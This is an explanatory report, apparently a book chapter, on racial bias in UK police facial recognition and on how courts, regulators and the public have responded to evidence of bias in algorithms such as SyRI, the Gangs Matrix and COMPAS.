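The Home Office had said the bias arose "in a limited set of circumstances". Later in December 2025, Wilding and Boffey reported what had happened before the tests became public. Their article, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, was a joint investigation by the newsroom Liberty Investigates and the Guardian.

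Internal documents showed that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 from an earlier laboratory review, which found more incorrect matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold for matches, which greatly reduced the bias. The change also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent, and the documents recorded a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the month after issuing it.

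The police did lose leads. Forces ran more than 250,000 searches in 2024, or about 21,000 a month, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. At that rate, the change would have cut the number of searches with a possible match from about 11,700 a month to 2,900. But the documents do not show how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person, which the police needed to know to judge the change.

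The drop is surprisingly large, because in the laboratory tests the software still found 92 per cent of the people who were in the database when the threshold was 0.90. One explanation is that many of the lost leads were false matches. Another is that real search images are much worse than the volunteers' photographs. A blurred face from a shop camera will score lower against the right person's custody photograph, so a high threshold will discard more correct matches. Both explanations are probably true to some extent. Forces could measure this by checking how many leads from before the change ended in a confirmed identification.

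Some of the bias was known even earlier. Wilding and Boffey report that Home Office tests in 2022 found more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups.

The Home Office and the NPCC both refused to tell the reporters which threshold forces were using, but published figures suggest it is about 0.80 or lower. The Home Office says that at the police's operational setting the software returns the right person, if present, in over 99 per cent of searches. In the laboratory's results, this happens only at thresholds of about 0.80 and below, since at 0.85 the figure is 97.4 per cent. If the Home Office was using the same results, the false positive rate for Black women at the police's setting was 9.9 per cent or higher in the test.

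### Why the police carried on

Officials mainly defend the software by saying that it only suggests possible matches. A trained operator compares the faces, then an investigator reviews the match and looks for other evidence before anyone acts. The Home Office calls the results intelligence, not evidence, and says these checks reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person. Its spokesperson also told the reporters that the technology would help "put criminals and rapists behind bars" and that a less biased algorithm was coming.

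Human checks matter because without them every false match would become an accusation. But the laboratory did not test these checks, and they are difficult because the software selects the photographs that most resemble the suspect. Human review can also reduce the number of errors without changing the ratio between groups. If operators reject nine in ten false matches for every group, Black women will still face ten false accusations for every one faced by a group with a tenth of their false positive rate.

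According to the NPCC's documents, no force had reported a wrongful arrest resulting from a search of the national database by November 2025. This is some reassurance, but a force may not learn that an arrest was wrongful or trace it back to the software. The statement also leaves out people whom officers questioned but did not arrest. *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, February 2026) describes how Thames Valley Police asked Hampshire's police to arrest Choudhury because of an alleged face recognition match. Gould, his lawyer, argues that Choudhury's skin colour and age made a false positive far more likely. That is consistent with the tests, although one arrest is not enough to show that bias caused the mistake.

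Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, said that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept the bias. The test results suggest that police would have to accept it mainly for poor images, where the software is also least reliable. With clear photographs, they could remove almost all the false matches and still find most suspects.

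Other officials were annoyed that nobody had told them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had met the Home Office and police bodies regularly but learned of the bias only in late November 2025. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The APCC, the association of elected police and crime commissioners, said it seemed clear that police had started using the tool "without adequate safeguards in place".

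### What the inspectors found

The Home Office answered the criticism partly by asking the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine retrospective facial recognition (RFR) searches. The inspectors published their report on 11 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's account, quotes their finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a match, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on the software that they took inappropriate action. Staff also searched with blurred images and images showing several faces.

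This is the most important evidence against the official defence, because the Home Office had relied on these checks. It had also said that police reissued their training and guidance after the tests, but the guidance had not reached everyone. The inspectors found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They warned that officers could arrest the wrong person, but did not count how often this had happened and described heavy reliance on the software as rare.

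Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch said police were not logging their searches, so people could become suspects without realising why. Without logs, no one could calculate how often a match leads to the wrong person, or whether that happens more to some groups. The NPCC's lead on facial recognition, Ben Russell, said the police were committed to using it ethically and were pleased that the inspectors had recognised its "exciting possibilities".

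The inspectors' figures also suggest that police have not returned to the stricter threshold. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by a company that sells face comparison software, reports that police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. The share was 14 per cent under the stricter threshold and 56 per cent before it. Better images or a different way of counting could explain some of the rise, but a strict threshold would be unlikely to produce a share of 74 per cent.

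### The force that paused

Essex Police did stop, though its case involved live cameras and different evidence. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, reported that the force suspended live facial recognition after academics found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnic groups. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that the force had identified possible problems with accuracy and bias and paused its use before the regulator's audit.

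A camera system can be more likely to identify Black people without being more likely to misidentify them. If cameras recognise wanted Black people more reliably than wanted white people, police miss more white suspects and stop more Black people from the same watchlist. This is unequal treatment even when each match is correct. Essex could also suspend its cameras more easily than the national police could give up a database search that every force uses.

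Other forces' cameras may perform differently. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a Cambridge research centre, noted that in the laboratory's 2023 tests the Metropolitan Police's live system had a very low false positive rate, with no significant differences by race, age or sex, at a threshold of 0.6 or above, but performed worse below it. That threshold cannot be compared with those for the national database, because each algorithm uses its own scoring scale.

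For the same reason, the 9.9 per cent figure does not automatically apply to the Metropolitan Police's phone pilot, which was under way in November 2026. CaraComp's *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) quotes the figure in an article about the pilot, but it was measured on the software that searches the national database, at one threshold and against one set of photographs. The public would need a test of the phones' software, at the setting officers use, to know how often the phones are wrong. The phones also carry a different risk, because the person is in front of the officer and a false match can lead to an arrest on the spot.

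The ICO examined five police forces' use of facial recognition and made 107 recommendations in August 2026. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, it found that compliance "remains inconsistent overall" and asked for clearer responsibility among senior officers, better training and records, and limits on how long forces keep images. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that compliance was better for live cameras than for retrospective searches. This may be because a van with cameras is more likely to attract protesters than an operator at a desk.

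### A new algorithm and a new law

The Home Office's long-term response is to replace the software. The national database runs version 5.5 of a program by the German company Cognitec, which had reached version 5.9 when the test results were published. Cognitec told Biometric Update that upgrades since 5.5 had significantly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office bought a different algorithm from the French company Idemia and had the laboratory test it too.

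In December 2025 the Home Office said that police could use the new algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". By November 2026, its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described the algorithm as "without bias". The earlier wording is more careful, but the old algorithm also had such a setting for false matches. At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory found no statistically significant differences between groups. Forces rejected a stricter threshold because it gave them too few leads. The new algorithm will solve the problem only if it still gives enough leads from poor images at its unbiased setting, and if forces keep it there.

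The replacement is also late. In December 2025 the Home Office expected it to become operational in 2026, but in November 2026 it said forces could start to adopt it in 2027. Forces will have used the old software for more than two years after their chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. At the rates reported for 2024 and the year to March 2026, they will have run well over half a million searches in that time.

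The government announced plans for new legislation on 4 November 2026, after a public consultation that it had opened on the day it published the test results. The law would create an independent watchdog and require independent tests of police technology for bias by age, sex and race. If a force refused to follow the rules, the watchdog could ask a court to stop it using the technology. The law would let police use live cameras only where they believed wanted people might be present. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets out these plans, which Parliament would still have to enact.

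A duty to test would have made little difference in 2024, because the police had already tested the software and knew the result. A duty to publish the results promptly and disclose the threshold would have let outsiders object before the chiefs reversed their decision. Until such duties exist, the main legal protection is the general duty on public bodies to consider how their decisions affect different groups, which Ed Bridges used to win a case against South Wales Police in 2020.

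Meanwhile police are using the technology more. Elworthy (2026), in *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough*, reported in September that the government had spent £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans, and that Cambridgeshire's police had scanned 56,000 faces in Peterborough in their first operations with live cameras. The Metropolitan Police used live cameras in policing a protest for the first time in 2026, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. The force also tried fixed cameras on lampposts in Croydon, in south London, for six months. The Home Office credits that trial with 173 arrests and notes that crime in the area was 10.5 per cent lower than a year earlier, but without a comparison with similar areas nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the cameras.

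## What happens when the evidence reaches a court or a regulator?

Ed Bridges won his case against South Wales Police in 2020 without proving that its facial recognition software was biased. Earlier that year, campaigners in the Netherlands had defeated a welfare fraud detection system without knowing how it worked. Claimants can challenge the same system under several laws, each of which requires different evidence.

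| Legal claim | What the claimant has to show |
|---|---|
| Direct discrimination (Britain) | The authority treated someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait |
| Indirect discrimination (Britain) or disparate impact (United States) | A neutral-looking practice falls harder on a protected group, and the authority cannot justify it |
| Public sector equality duty (Britain) | The authority did not properly consider how its decision might affect protected groups |
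| Right to private life (Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights) | The authority interfered with private life, which it must then justify |
| Data protection (Europe) | The authority's records were inaccurate or excessive, or it shared them improperly |
| Equal protection (US Constitution) | Officials meant to treat a group worse |

Figures like those from ProPublica and the Dutch student-grant reporters matter most in claims of indirect discrimination or disparate impact. Under the equality duty, Article 8 and data protection law, a claimant can win because the authority failed to check its system, explain it or keep proper records. Campaigners who cannot inspect a system have good reason to bring claims on these grounds.

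### A fraud system nobody could check

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch government system for finding fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Benefit agencies, the tax office, the immigration service and local councils could pool their files on a neighbourhood. A foundation replaced people's names with codes and ran the files through a risk model. The model added up points for warning signs, with more points for rarer ones, and flagged anyone above a cut-off. Government analysts then reviewed the flagged people and could file a "risk report" on them without anyone having to tell them. The reports stayed on a register for two years.

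In March 2018 a group of human rights and privacy organisations sued the state, and the country's largest trade union federation later joined them. They argued that SyRI stigmatised poor areas, because inspectors who search only certain neighbourhoods will find fraud only there. The state confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. But the claimants did not have the model or a list of the people it had flagged, so they could not calculate an error rate for any group.

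The state would not show the model to the judges either, saying that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. It described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing files. The judges could not check this, according to the Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). They accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that the government could use new technology, including risk profiles, to fight it. They also accepted that SyRI might make biased links, for example to an immigration background, and found that nobody could tell whether the safeguards removed this risk. On 5 February 2020 the court held that the law behind SyRI breached Article 8 and was not binding on the claimant organisations or the people they represented.

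The state lost the SyRI case because it kept its model secret, although secrecy usually protects authorities by preventing outsiders from measuring and proving bias. Once the court accepted that SyRI interfered with private life, the state had to show that the interference was proportionate, and it could not do that without explaining the model.

The ruling did not settle the question of bias. The claimants had asked the court to order the state to disclose the models from two projects, but the judges refused and pointed them to a separate administrative procedure. Civio's later case over BOSCO had the opposite result. Civio won a right to the source code, but the court did not rule on whether the program was lawful.

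### A police force that had not found out

South Wales Police tested live facial recognition at about 50 events between 2017 and 2019, and may have scanned 500,000 faces. Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, was near the cameras twice. He challenged the force in the High Court and lost, but in August 2020 he won three of his five grounds on appeal. The judges found that the force's rules left officers too much choice about whom to look for and where, that its data protection assessment was deficient, and that it had breached its equality duty.

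The public sector equality duty matters most for evidence of bias. The High Court had rejected the claim under this duty because nobody had shown that the police's facial recognition software was biased. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal said this "put the cart before the horse", because the purpose of the duty is to make an authority look for information it might otherwise overlook.

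One of the force's two defences was that an officer always checked a match before anyone acted on it. The judges answered that people also make mistakes when identifying strangers, which is why courts warn juries about eyewitnesses, and that a human check did not establish whether the software was biased. British police offered the same defence for their database searches five years later.

The other defence was a review by one of the force's officers, Dominic Edgell, of 290 alerts, 208 of them false. White people accounted for about 98 per cent of both the correct and the false alerts, so Edgell saw no sign of racial bias. But a false positive rate also depends on how many people walked past without causing an alert, and the force could not find out their ethnicity because the system deletes unmatched faces to protect privacy. The watchlist could also have affected the result, because if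 nearly everyone on it was white, the people who resembled them would mostly be white too.

In Edgell's figures, 82 per cent of the alerts for women were false, compared with 66 per cent for men. Many of the false alerts for women came from two faces on the watchlist that were so generic that they resembled many passers-by. The difference does not prove bias, because if few wanted women passed the cameras, most alerts for women would be false even if the system wrongly flagged women at the same low rate as men.

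Bridges's expert, the computer scientist Anil Jain, could not determine whether the software was biased because the manufacturer, NEC, kept the details of its training photographs confidential. The judges said NEC's position might be understandable, but the force still had to meet its own duty and could not pass it on to a supplier. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, welcomed the decision as guidance on whether the government or the person affected should have to test an algorithm.

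Bridges won only a declaration that the force had broken the law. The equality duty governs how an authority makes a decision, and an authority that has rigorously considered the effects may decide for itself how much weight to give them. The police chiefs who learned in 2024 that their database software was biased, and then returned to the old threshold, could try to defend themselves on this basis. They would have to show that they had weighed the harm to Black and Asian people with an open mind, as well as the lost leads.

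### The visa tool

While Bridges was waiting for his judgment, the Home Office withdrew an algorithm it had used for years to sort visa applications. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants had challenged this "streaming tool" with the help of Foxglove, a legal campaign group. According to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), the tool took account of applicants' nationality, which the claimants argued was direct race discrimination. British equality law treats nationality as part of race, so the claimants could rely on the rule itself without showing a pattern of results.

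They also argued that the tool was irrational because it created a feedback loop. Officials were more likely to refuse applicants from "suspect" countries, and the high refusal rate then justified keeping those countries on the suspect list. Critics of predictive policing describe the same loop, with arrests instead of refusals.

On 3 August 2020, government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the visa algorithm from 7 August while it redesigned the process. The new design would take account of "unconscious bias" and the use of nationality. Foxglove said the Home Office had "caved in", but the department told reporters it did not accept the claimants' allegations, according to Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020).

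The claimants might not have won in court. British law lets ministers authorise some differences of treatment by nationality in immigration decisions, and a judge would have had to decide whether this exception covered the tool. By withdrawing it, the Home Office avoided a ruling that campaigners could have used against other systems.

### The Gangs Matrix

The Metropolitan Police created the Gangs Violence Matrix, a database of people whom officers believed to be in gangs, in 2012, the year after riots in London. Each person had a score for the harm they might cause, which placed them in a red, amber or green category. Police shared the information with other public bodies.

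The human rights organisation Amnesty International raised concerns about the Matrix with the ICO, the data protection regulator, which began investigating in October 2017. In May 2018 Amnesty published *Trapped in the Matrix*, which drew on information requests and interviews and reported that 78 per cent of the people on the Matrix were Black. Black people were 13 per cent of London's population and, in police figures, 27 per cent of those responsible for serious youth violence. About 40 per cent of the people listed had a harm score of zero.

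The comparison with youth violence is better than the one with population, but much youth violence has nothing to do with gangs, so the gap between 27 and 78 per cent does not measure police bias exactly. The police had more trouble explaining the zero scores, because their own scoring showed that they were keeping hundreds of people on a list of violent gang members without recent evidence that they were violent.

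In November 2018 the ICO issued an enforcement notice, a legal order to comply with data protection law, after finding "multiple and serious breaches" that could harm the disproportionate number of young Black men on the Gangs Matrix, according to the Youth Justice Legal Centre's *ICO finds Gangs Matrix breached Data Protection Laws* (2018). The database did not clearly separate victims of gang crime from offenders, and some boroughs kept informal lists of people who should no longer have been on it. The force also had no equality impact assessment to show that it had considered discrimination. The ICO accepted that the database had a valid purpose and did not order the police to close it.

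Amnesty said in its response, *Gangs Matrix*, that the investigation had confirmed "a lot of our own findings". Amnesty's complaint had prompted the investigation, and the regulator could demand files that Amnesty could not. But the order concerned how the force stored, secured and shared data, so the force could comply without reducing the share of Black people on the list.

The number of people on the Matrix then fell to 1,933 by November 2022, down from a peak of 3,881 in August 2017, according to BBC News' *Gang Violence Matrix*. Removing people with little evidence against them corrected the individual records, but the proportion of Black people on the list hardly changed. The Jersey Evening Post reported that 79 per cent of those who remained were Black, one percentage point more than in Amnesty's report.

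### The settlement and the replacement

The legal challenge came from UNJUST UK, a campaign group, and Awate Suleiman, a musician who had asked the police whether he was on the Matrix. The police took two years to answer, then said they could "neither confirm nor deny" it. He learned that he had never been on it only after he took legal action, according to BBC News' *Met Police scraps controversial gang database*. The claimants, represented by the civil liberties group Liberty, argued that the Matrix discriminated against Black people and breached data protection law and the right to private life.

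The police settled in November 2022, shortly before the High Court was due to hear the case. They admitted that the Matrix was operating unlawfully, that it breached the right to private life, and that its racial disproportionality was "unacceptably high". It is less clear whether they admitted unlawful discrimination. Mountford Chambers' *Escaping the Matrix* reports that they did, while Liberty's *Met to overhaul 'racist' Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge* (2022) leads with the breach of private life and mentions the over-representation of Black people separately.

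The Metropolitan Police did refer to race in its own explanation. In *Gangs Violence Matrix to be redesigned as focus on tackling violence continues* (2022), it said that a review by the Mayor's office, published on 31 October, had shown that disproportionality remained, and that the force had therefore removed more than 1,100 people from the green category. The evidence it cited was official, but the Mayor's office had been monitoring the Matrix since the controversy of 2018. The approaching hearing presumably influenced the force too.

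The force stopped using the Matrix altogether on 13 February 2024, again saying that it had listened to concerns about disproportionality. Outsiders had shown a large racial disparity, and the force had accepted it and cited it as a reason for closing the system. This is stronger evidence of influence than in Los Angeles or Chicago, although the closure came nearly six years after Amnesty's report and no judge ever ruled on the disparity.

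The replacement, the Violence Harm Assessment, scores people on the offences recorded against them, lists them for a limited time, and does not share their data with other agencies. These changes address much of the ICO's criticism. But Ffrench and Whitfield, writing for lawyers after the Matrix closed, report that 67 per cent of the people on the new list were Black and that the police could not explain why. That is 12 percentage points lower than on the Matrix, but still about five times the Black share of London's population. As with the arrest figures in Los Angeles, the total does not show how much of the disparity reflects uneven policing.

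### A court that refused the statistics

In April 2026, a court ruled against campaigners who had challenged the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition. One claimant was Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker whom officers had stopped near London Bridge after the cameras mistook him for his brother. The other was Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. They argued that the force's policy gave officers too much choice about where to put the cameras.

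Their main statistical evidence came from Martin Utley, a professor of operational research. The policy allowed cameras in crime hotspots, defined as areas in the top quarter for crime or for rising crime within each police district, and on the routes into them. Utley estimated that this covered 85 per cent of London. The police objected that he had included back gardens and the Thames, and put the usable part of the hotspots at 7.6 per cent of the city. Utley then counted only roads and paths, and estimated that the hotspots and access routes covered 62 per cent of them. Part of the gap probably arises because the police figure is a share of the whole city, including buildings and rivers where nobody would put a camera van.

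In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the High Court decided the case without choosing between the figures. It refused to admit Utley's reports because the share of a city that a policy covers does not by itself determine whether the policy is lawful. It also rejected most of Carlo's evidence as opinion. She had watched many deployments, but the court found that she was acting as an advocate, not an impartial expert. Outsiders who produce counter-data often campaign against the system they measure, so they may face the same objection.

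The claimants' barrister suggested that police might deploy the cameras disproportionately in areas where ethnic minorities live. The judges called this "no more than faintly asserted". They accepted that a policy with discriminatory effects could be unlawful, but they had been given little evidence of such effects. The claimants also did not use the equality duty. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) called this a missed opportunity. A claim about the software's accuracy would have been difficult, because nobody challenged the police's account of the favourable 2023 laboratory test.

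The case still had some effect outside the courtroom. After it began, the police narrowed their watchlist policy by removing broad categories such as "associates" of wanted people, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*. They also paid Thompson a settlement over the stop. He intends to appeal against the judgment.

### COMPAS in the Wisconsin Supreme Court

American courts have been more tolerant of secret scores than the court in The Hague. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard from Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to two charges after police connected him with a drive-by shooting. The judge had referred to his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not test the scores because Northpointe kept its method secret, that they described groups rather than him as an individual, and that they improperly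 took account of his sex. He did not claim racial bias.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Eric Loomis in July 2016. It reasoned that he could check the answers and records that went into his scores from COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, and that judges could consider the tool as long as it did not determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. The court also required written warnings in every pre-sentence report that contains the scores. These must explain that the method is secret, that the scores rely on group data, that no validation study had been done for Wisconsin, and that COMPAS was not designed for sentencing. They must also mention that studies have questioned whether it disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high risk.

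The state's highest court cited ProPublica's Broward County analysis only seven weeks after its publication, and turned this outside evidence of bias into a caution to judges. It is hard to see how a judge should act on that caution, because it does not include the size of the error. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

In both cases, the model's owner would not disclose it. The missing evidence counted against the side that had to prove its case. This was the Dutch state in one case, which had to justify interfering with private life, and Loomis in the other, who had to show that the score had made his sentencing unfair.

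### Proving intent in the United States

A person who accuses an American police force of racial bias under the Constitution usually has to prove that officials intended to discriminate. Statistics may not be enough, as the Supreme Court showed in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). Warren McCleskey, a Black man on death row in Georgia, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases by the law professor David Baldus and his colleagues. After adjusting for other factors, they found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high for defendants charged with killing a white person as for those charged with killing a Black person. The Court assumed the study was valid but ruled against McCleskey 5–4, because he had not shown that anyone in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose.

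Intent is even harder to prove when a decision comes from software, because the developers may never have used race and the officials may not understand the model. A plaintiff would need something like the paper in which the company behind LASER recommended targeting areas with more Black residents.

Until recently, campaigners could also use federal regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VI bans race discrimination by bodies that receive federal money, including most large police forces, and the regulations also banned practices with a disparate impact. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that private people could not sue to enforce those regulations, so campaigners with a bias statistic had to persuade a federal agency to act on it.

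In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which told agencies to make enforcing disparate impact rules a low priority and to begin repealing them. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025, without asking for public comment. The administration argues that Title VI bans only intentional discrimination, and that disparate impact rules push organisations to balance their decisions by race. Supporters of the old rules reply that a practice can do the same damage whether or not it is intended, and that officials rarely write down a discriminatory motive.

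The repeal did not affect state laws. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003, for example, lets people sue state and local authorities over policies with discriminatory effects, whatever the intent. Chicago residents can therefore bring claims about police software that people in states without such a law cannot.

### Do courts prefer procedure to statistics?

SyRI, Bridges and the ICO's notice suggest that judges and regulators are more willing to enforce duties to test, explain and keep accurate records than to accept an outsider's figures on bias. A court can more easily decide whether a police force tested its software than which of two experts is right about whether the software is biased. The judges in Bridges said it was not their role to resolve the disagreement between Jain and the manufacturer's witness.

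But the evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks. The SyRI claimants and Bridges had no bias statistic for a court to reject, and Thompson and Carlo's statistics were about geography. The Home Office and the Metropolitan Police gave way before a judge could rule on discrimination, perhaps because they expected to lose. McCleskey is the clearest case of a court setting aside a serious statistic, and that decision depended on the American requirement to prove discriminatory intent.

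European judges have accepted outsiders' figures in a case that did not involve an algorithm. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), lawyers for 18 Roma children sent questionnaires to head teachers in Ostrava and found that about half of Roma pupils were in special schools, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of other pupils. The European Court of Human Rights thought the figures might not be entirely reliable but were strong enough to require the government to justify the difference. The government could not, and the children won. The questionnaires resemble the Dutch reporters' survey of lawyers, which led a government to check its own data. The pending French benefits case could show whether a court will treat a risk score the same way.

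An authority that loses on procedural grounds can also easily respond by improving its procedures. After Bridges, the Metropolitan Police wrote detailed criteria for where it could use live cameras and whom it could look for. In 2026 the High Court relied on those criteria to distinguish the force's policy from the one that failed in Bridges, and the force kept using the cameras.

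## Why does the same evidence of bias lead people to opposite conclusions?

Judges can apply a legal test to a bias statistic or refuse to admit it, but police officers, campaigners and voters have no shared test, so two people can accept the same statistic and want opposite responses to it. Ziosi and Pruss interviewed people in and around Chicago about one finding of bias. Psychologists have run experiments on whether evidence of racial disparity makes the public want reform, and on whether discrimination angers people less when software is responsible.

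### A finding that could justify more police or fewer

The finding came from the crime forecasting model that Rotaru and colleagues at the University of Chicago published in 2022. The model forecasts crime week by week in areas about 300 metres across, based on how crimes in one part of the city follow crimes in another. Given a week with a crime and a week without one, it rates the week with the crime as higher risk about nine times in ten.

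Rotaru and colleagues used only violent crimes (homicide, assault and battery) and property crimes (burglary, theft and car theft). The University of Chicago explains that people are likely to report these crimes even where they distrust the police, and that officers' choices distort the records less than they distort records of drug offences or traffic stops. The data should therefore be less prone to the feedback loop that Lum and Isaac simulated with Oakland's drug offences.

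The researchers modelled arrests separately and found that arrests rose with crime in wealthier neighbourhoods but not in poorer ones. They reported this bias by wealth in eight American cities. It is the opposite of the usual complaint about predictive policing, because poor areas get too few arrests for the amount of crime they have.

Whether fewer arrests are bad for poor residents depends on what one thinks an arrest does. If arrests protect victims, poor neighbourhoods are getting less protection than rich ones and should have more police. If arrests mostly damage families and neighbourhoods, sending more officers would make things worse. Rotaru and colleagues took the more favourable view of policing and recommended allocating patrols by need. They also warned that others might misuse their results to justify more police intervention in high-crime neighbourhoods, which are often more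 racially diverse. Residents could not easily tell whether extra patrols followed the recommendation or misused the results.

Researchers can at least measure the two complaints separately. *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing*, another study of Chicago, counts for each ethnic group where a model predicts more crime than occurred and where it predicts less. Overprediction could lead to too much policing, and underprediction to too little.

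### Six uses of the evidence

Ziosi and Pruss interviewed 18 people: seven from community organisations, six researchers (one of whom had helped develop the model), and five from the public sector, including two police officers. They grouped the ways people used evidence of bias into six categories.

| Use | What people do with the evidence | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reform | Ask for fairer policing within the present system | A county commissioner wanted police officers and judges to take training on unconscious bias |
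| Reaffirm | Deny the bias, or use it to defend what police already do | An officer wanted more police in Black and Latino neighbourhoods to deter crime |
| Reject | Oppose the software altogether | The leader of a group for people returning from prison said it was racist and had to stop |
| Reveal | Collect counter-data about officials | Researchers used records requests to publish a dataset on police misconduct |
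| Reframe | Argue that crime comes from social conditions | A member of a safety initiative compared the justice system to a hospital with only an emergency room |
| Repair | Put the effort into rebuilding communities | An organiser asked how the information could help to build healthy communities |

Only "reveal" produces new evidence. The group that published the misconduct data also worked with victims of police violence to train a simple program on residents' complaints. The program grouped complaints by what families said police had done to them, whereas official categories such as "operation and personnel violation" give little information about what happened. Another researcher argued against relying on police records for this work, saying that several forces in Louisiana had targeted Latino people and recorded them as white on their tickets, which hid the disparity.

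The same person could use the evidence in more than one way. The county commissioner who wanted training for individuals also described Chicago's long history of segregation. One of the two police officers wanted a fairer force but thought predictive software would keep officers at their desks, away from what he called "a social job". Even a developer of the model did not want police to use it directly to decide where to send patrols.

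### An officer and an organiser

The other officer was the most enthusiastic person in the study. He said that nearly all the victims and suspects in high-crime areas were Black or Latino, and asked how there could be a bias "if in that triangle it's all the same race". "We're there because the data says that's where we need to be," he said.

The leader of the group for people returning from prison, who had personal experience of the justice system, looked at the same kind of data and concluded that the software "just cannot be neutral". The leader wanted nobody to use it because the harm would fall on "people that look like me".

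The officer's argument about the triangle doesn't answer Rotaru and colleagues, because they compared neighbourhoods with each other. Police can treat everyone within an area alike and still respond differently to crime in rich and poor areas. But he had a point about the crimes in the model, because records of murder and burglary show where crime happens better than drug arrests do. The organiser's objection would hold even if the records were perfect, because a forecast would still send armed officers to particular streets, and the organiser did not trust what they would do there.

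They also disagreed about openness. The officer called the model's public code "a winner" because it let police say they had nothing to hide, and he thought AI could help market the force as accountable. An organiser from a different association replied, in effect, that the model's makers had a greater duty to think about how others would use it because they had published the code. The officer wanted to acquire the model. The researchers had offered their work partly as a way to audit the police, but the police could have ended up using it as equipment and publicity.

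Some disagreements were about facts. The officer said a "silent majority" in Black and Latino neighbourhoods wanted the police there. A member of a community safety initiative accepted that many older Black residents ask for more police, but thought they did so "because it's the only tool they know". A survey that asked residents to choose between patrols and other services with the same budget would test both claims, but it would not settle whether a city should follow their preference.

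### How far the interviews go

The study shows that these six uses exist but doesn't measure how common they are. Ziosi and Pruss interviewed 18 of the 62 people they approached, and those with strong opinions may have been more willing to talk. The sample included only two police officers, too few to represent a force of thousands. The interviews covered one metropolitan area, and no police department was using the model, so nobody could describe how it had affected their work or their street.

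Only eight of the 18 people had direct experience or knowledge of the model. Others talked about policing or AI in general, and one academic who had read the research said he or she could "barely understand" it. Some people may therefore have reached opposite conclusions because they had different evidence in mind.

Ziosi and Pruss state that they oppose the development of this model and similar ones, and that they want evidence of bias to challenge the present system. This may have affected how they sorted the answers. They put academics who favoured better police coverage of poor neighbourhoods under "reform", but put the officer who wanted more police in the same places under "reaffirm" as well. The distinction depends partly on what they thought the officer meant. They found that people with more power tended to blame individual prejudice and trust technology, while those with experience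 of prison tended to blame the system. The sample was so small that a few different interviewees could have weakened this pattern.

### Do stark figures backfire?

Hetey and Eberhardt (2014) found in *Racial Disparities in Incarceration* that a larger racial disparity persuaded fewer white Americans than a smaller one did, although campaigners who publish such disparities usually assume the opposite.

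In 2012 a researcher showed each of 62 white registered voters at a train station near San Francisco a 40-second video of 80 prisoners' photographs. In one version, 25 per cent of the prisoners were Black, roughly the share in California's prisons. In the other, 45 per cent were Black, roughly the share among those serving long sentences under the state's "three strikes" law, which could imprison someone for life for a minor third offence. The researcher then asked the voters to sign a real petition to soften the law. Both groups thought the law was too harsh, but 52 per cent of those who had seen fewer Black prisoners signed, compared with 27 per cent of the others.

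In the second experiment, in 2013, 164 white New Yorkers read that the state's prisoners were either 40 or 60 per cent Black. They then said whether they would have signed a petition against "stop and frisk", the police practice of stopping and searching people on the street. A third of those who read the lower figure said they would have signed, compared with 12 per cent of those who read the higher one. Those who read the higher figure were also more worried about crime, by about half a point on a six-point scale, and the researchers concluded that this fear partly explained why fewer of them would have signed.

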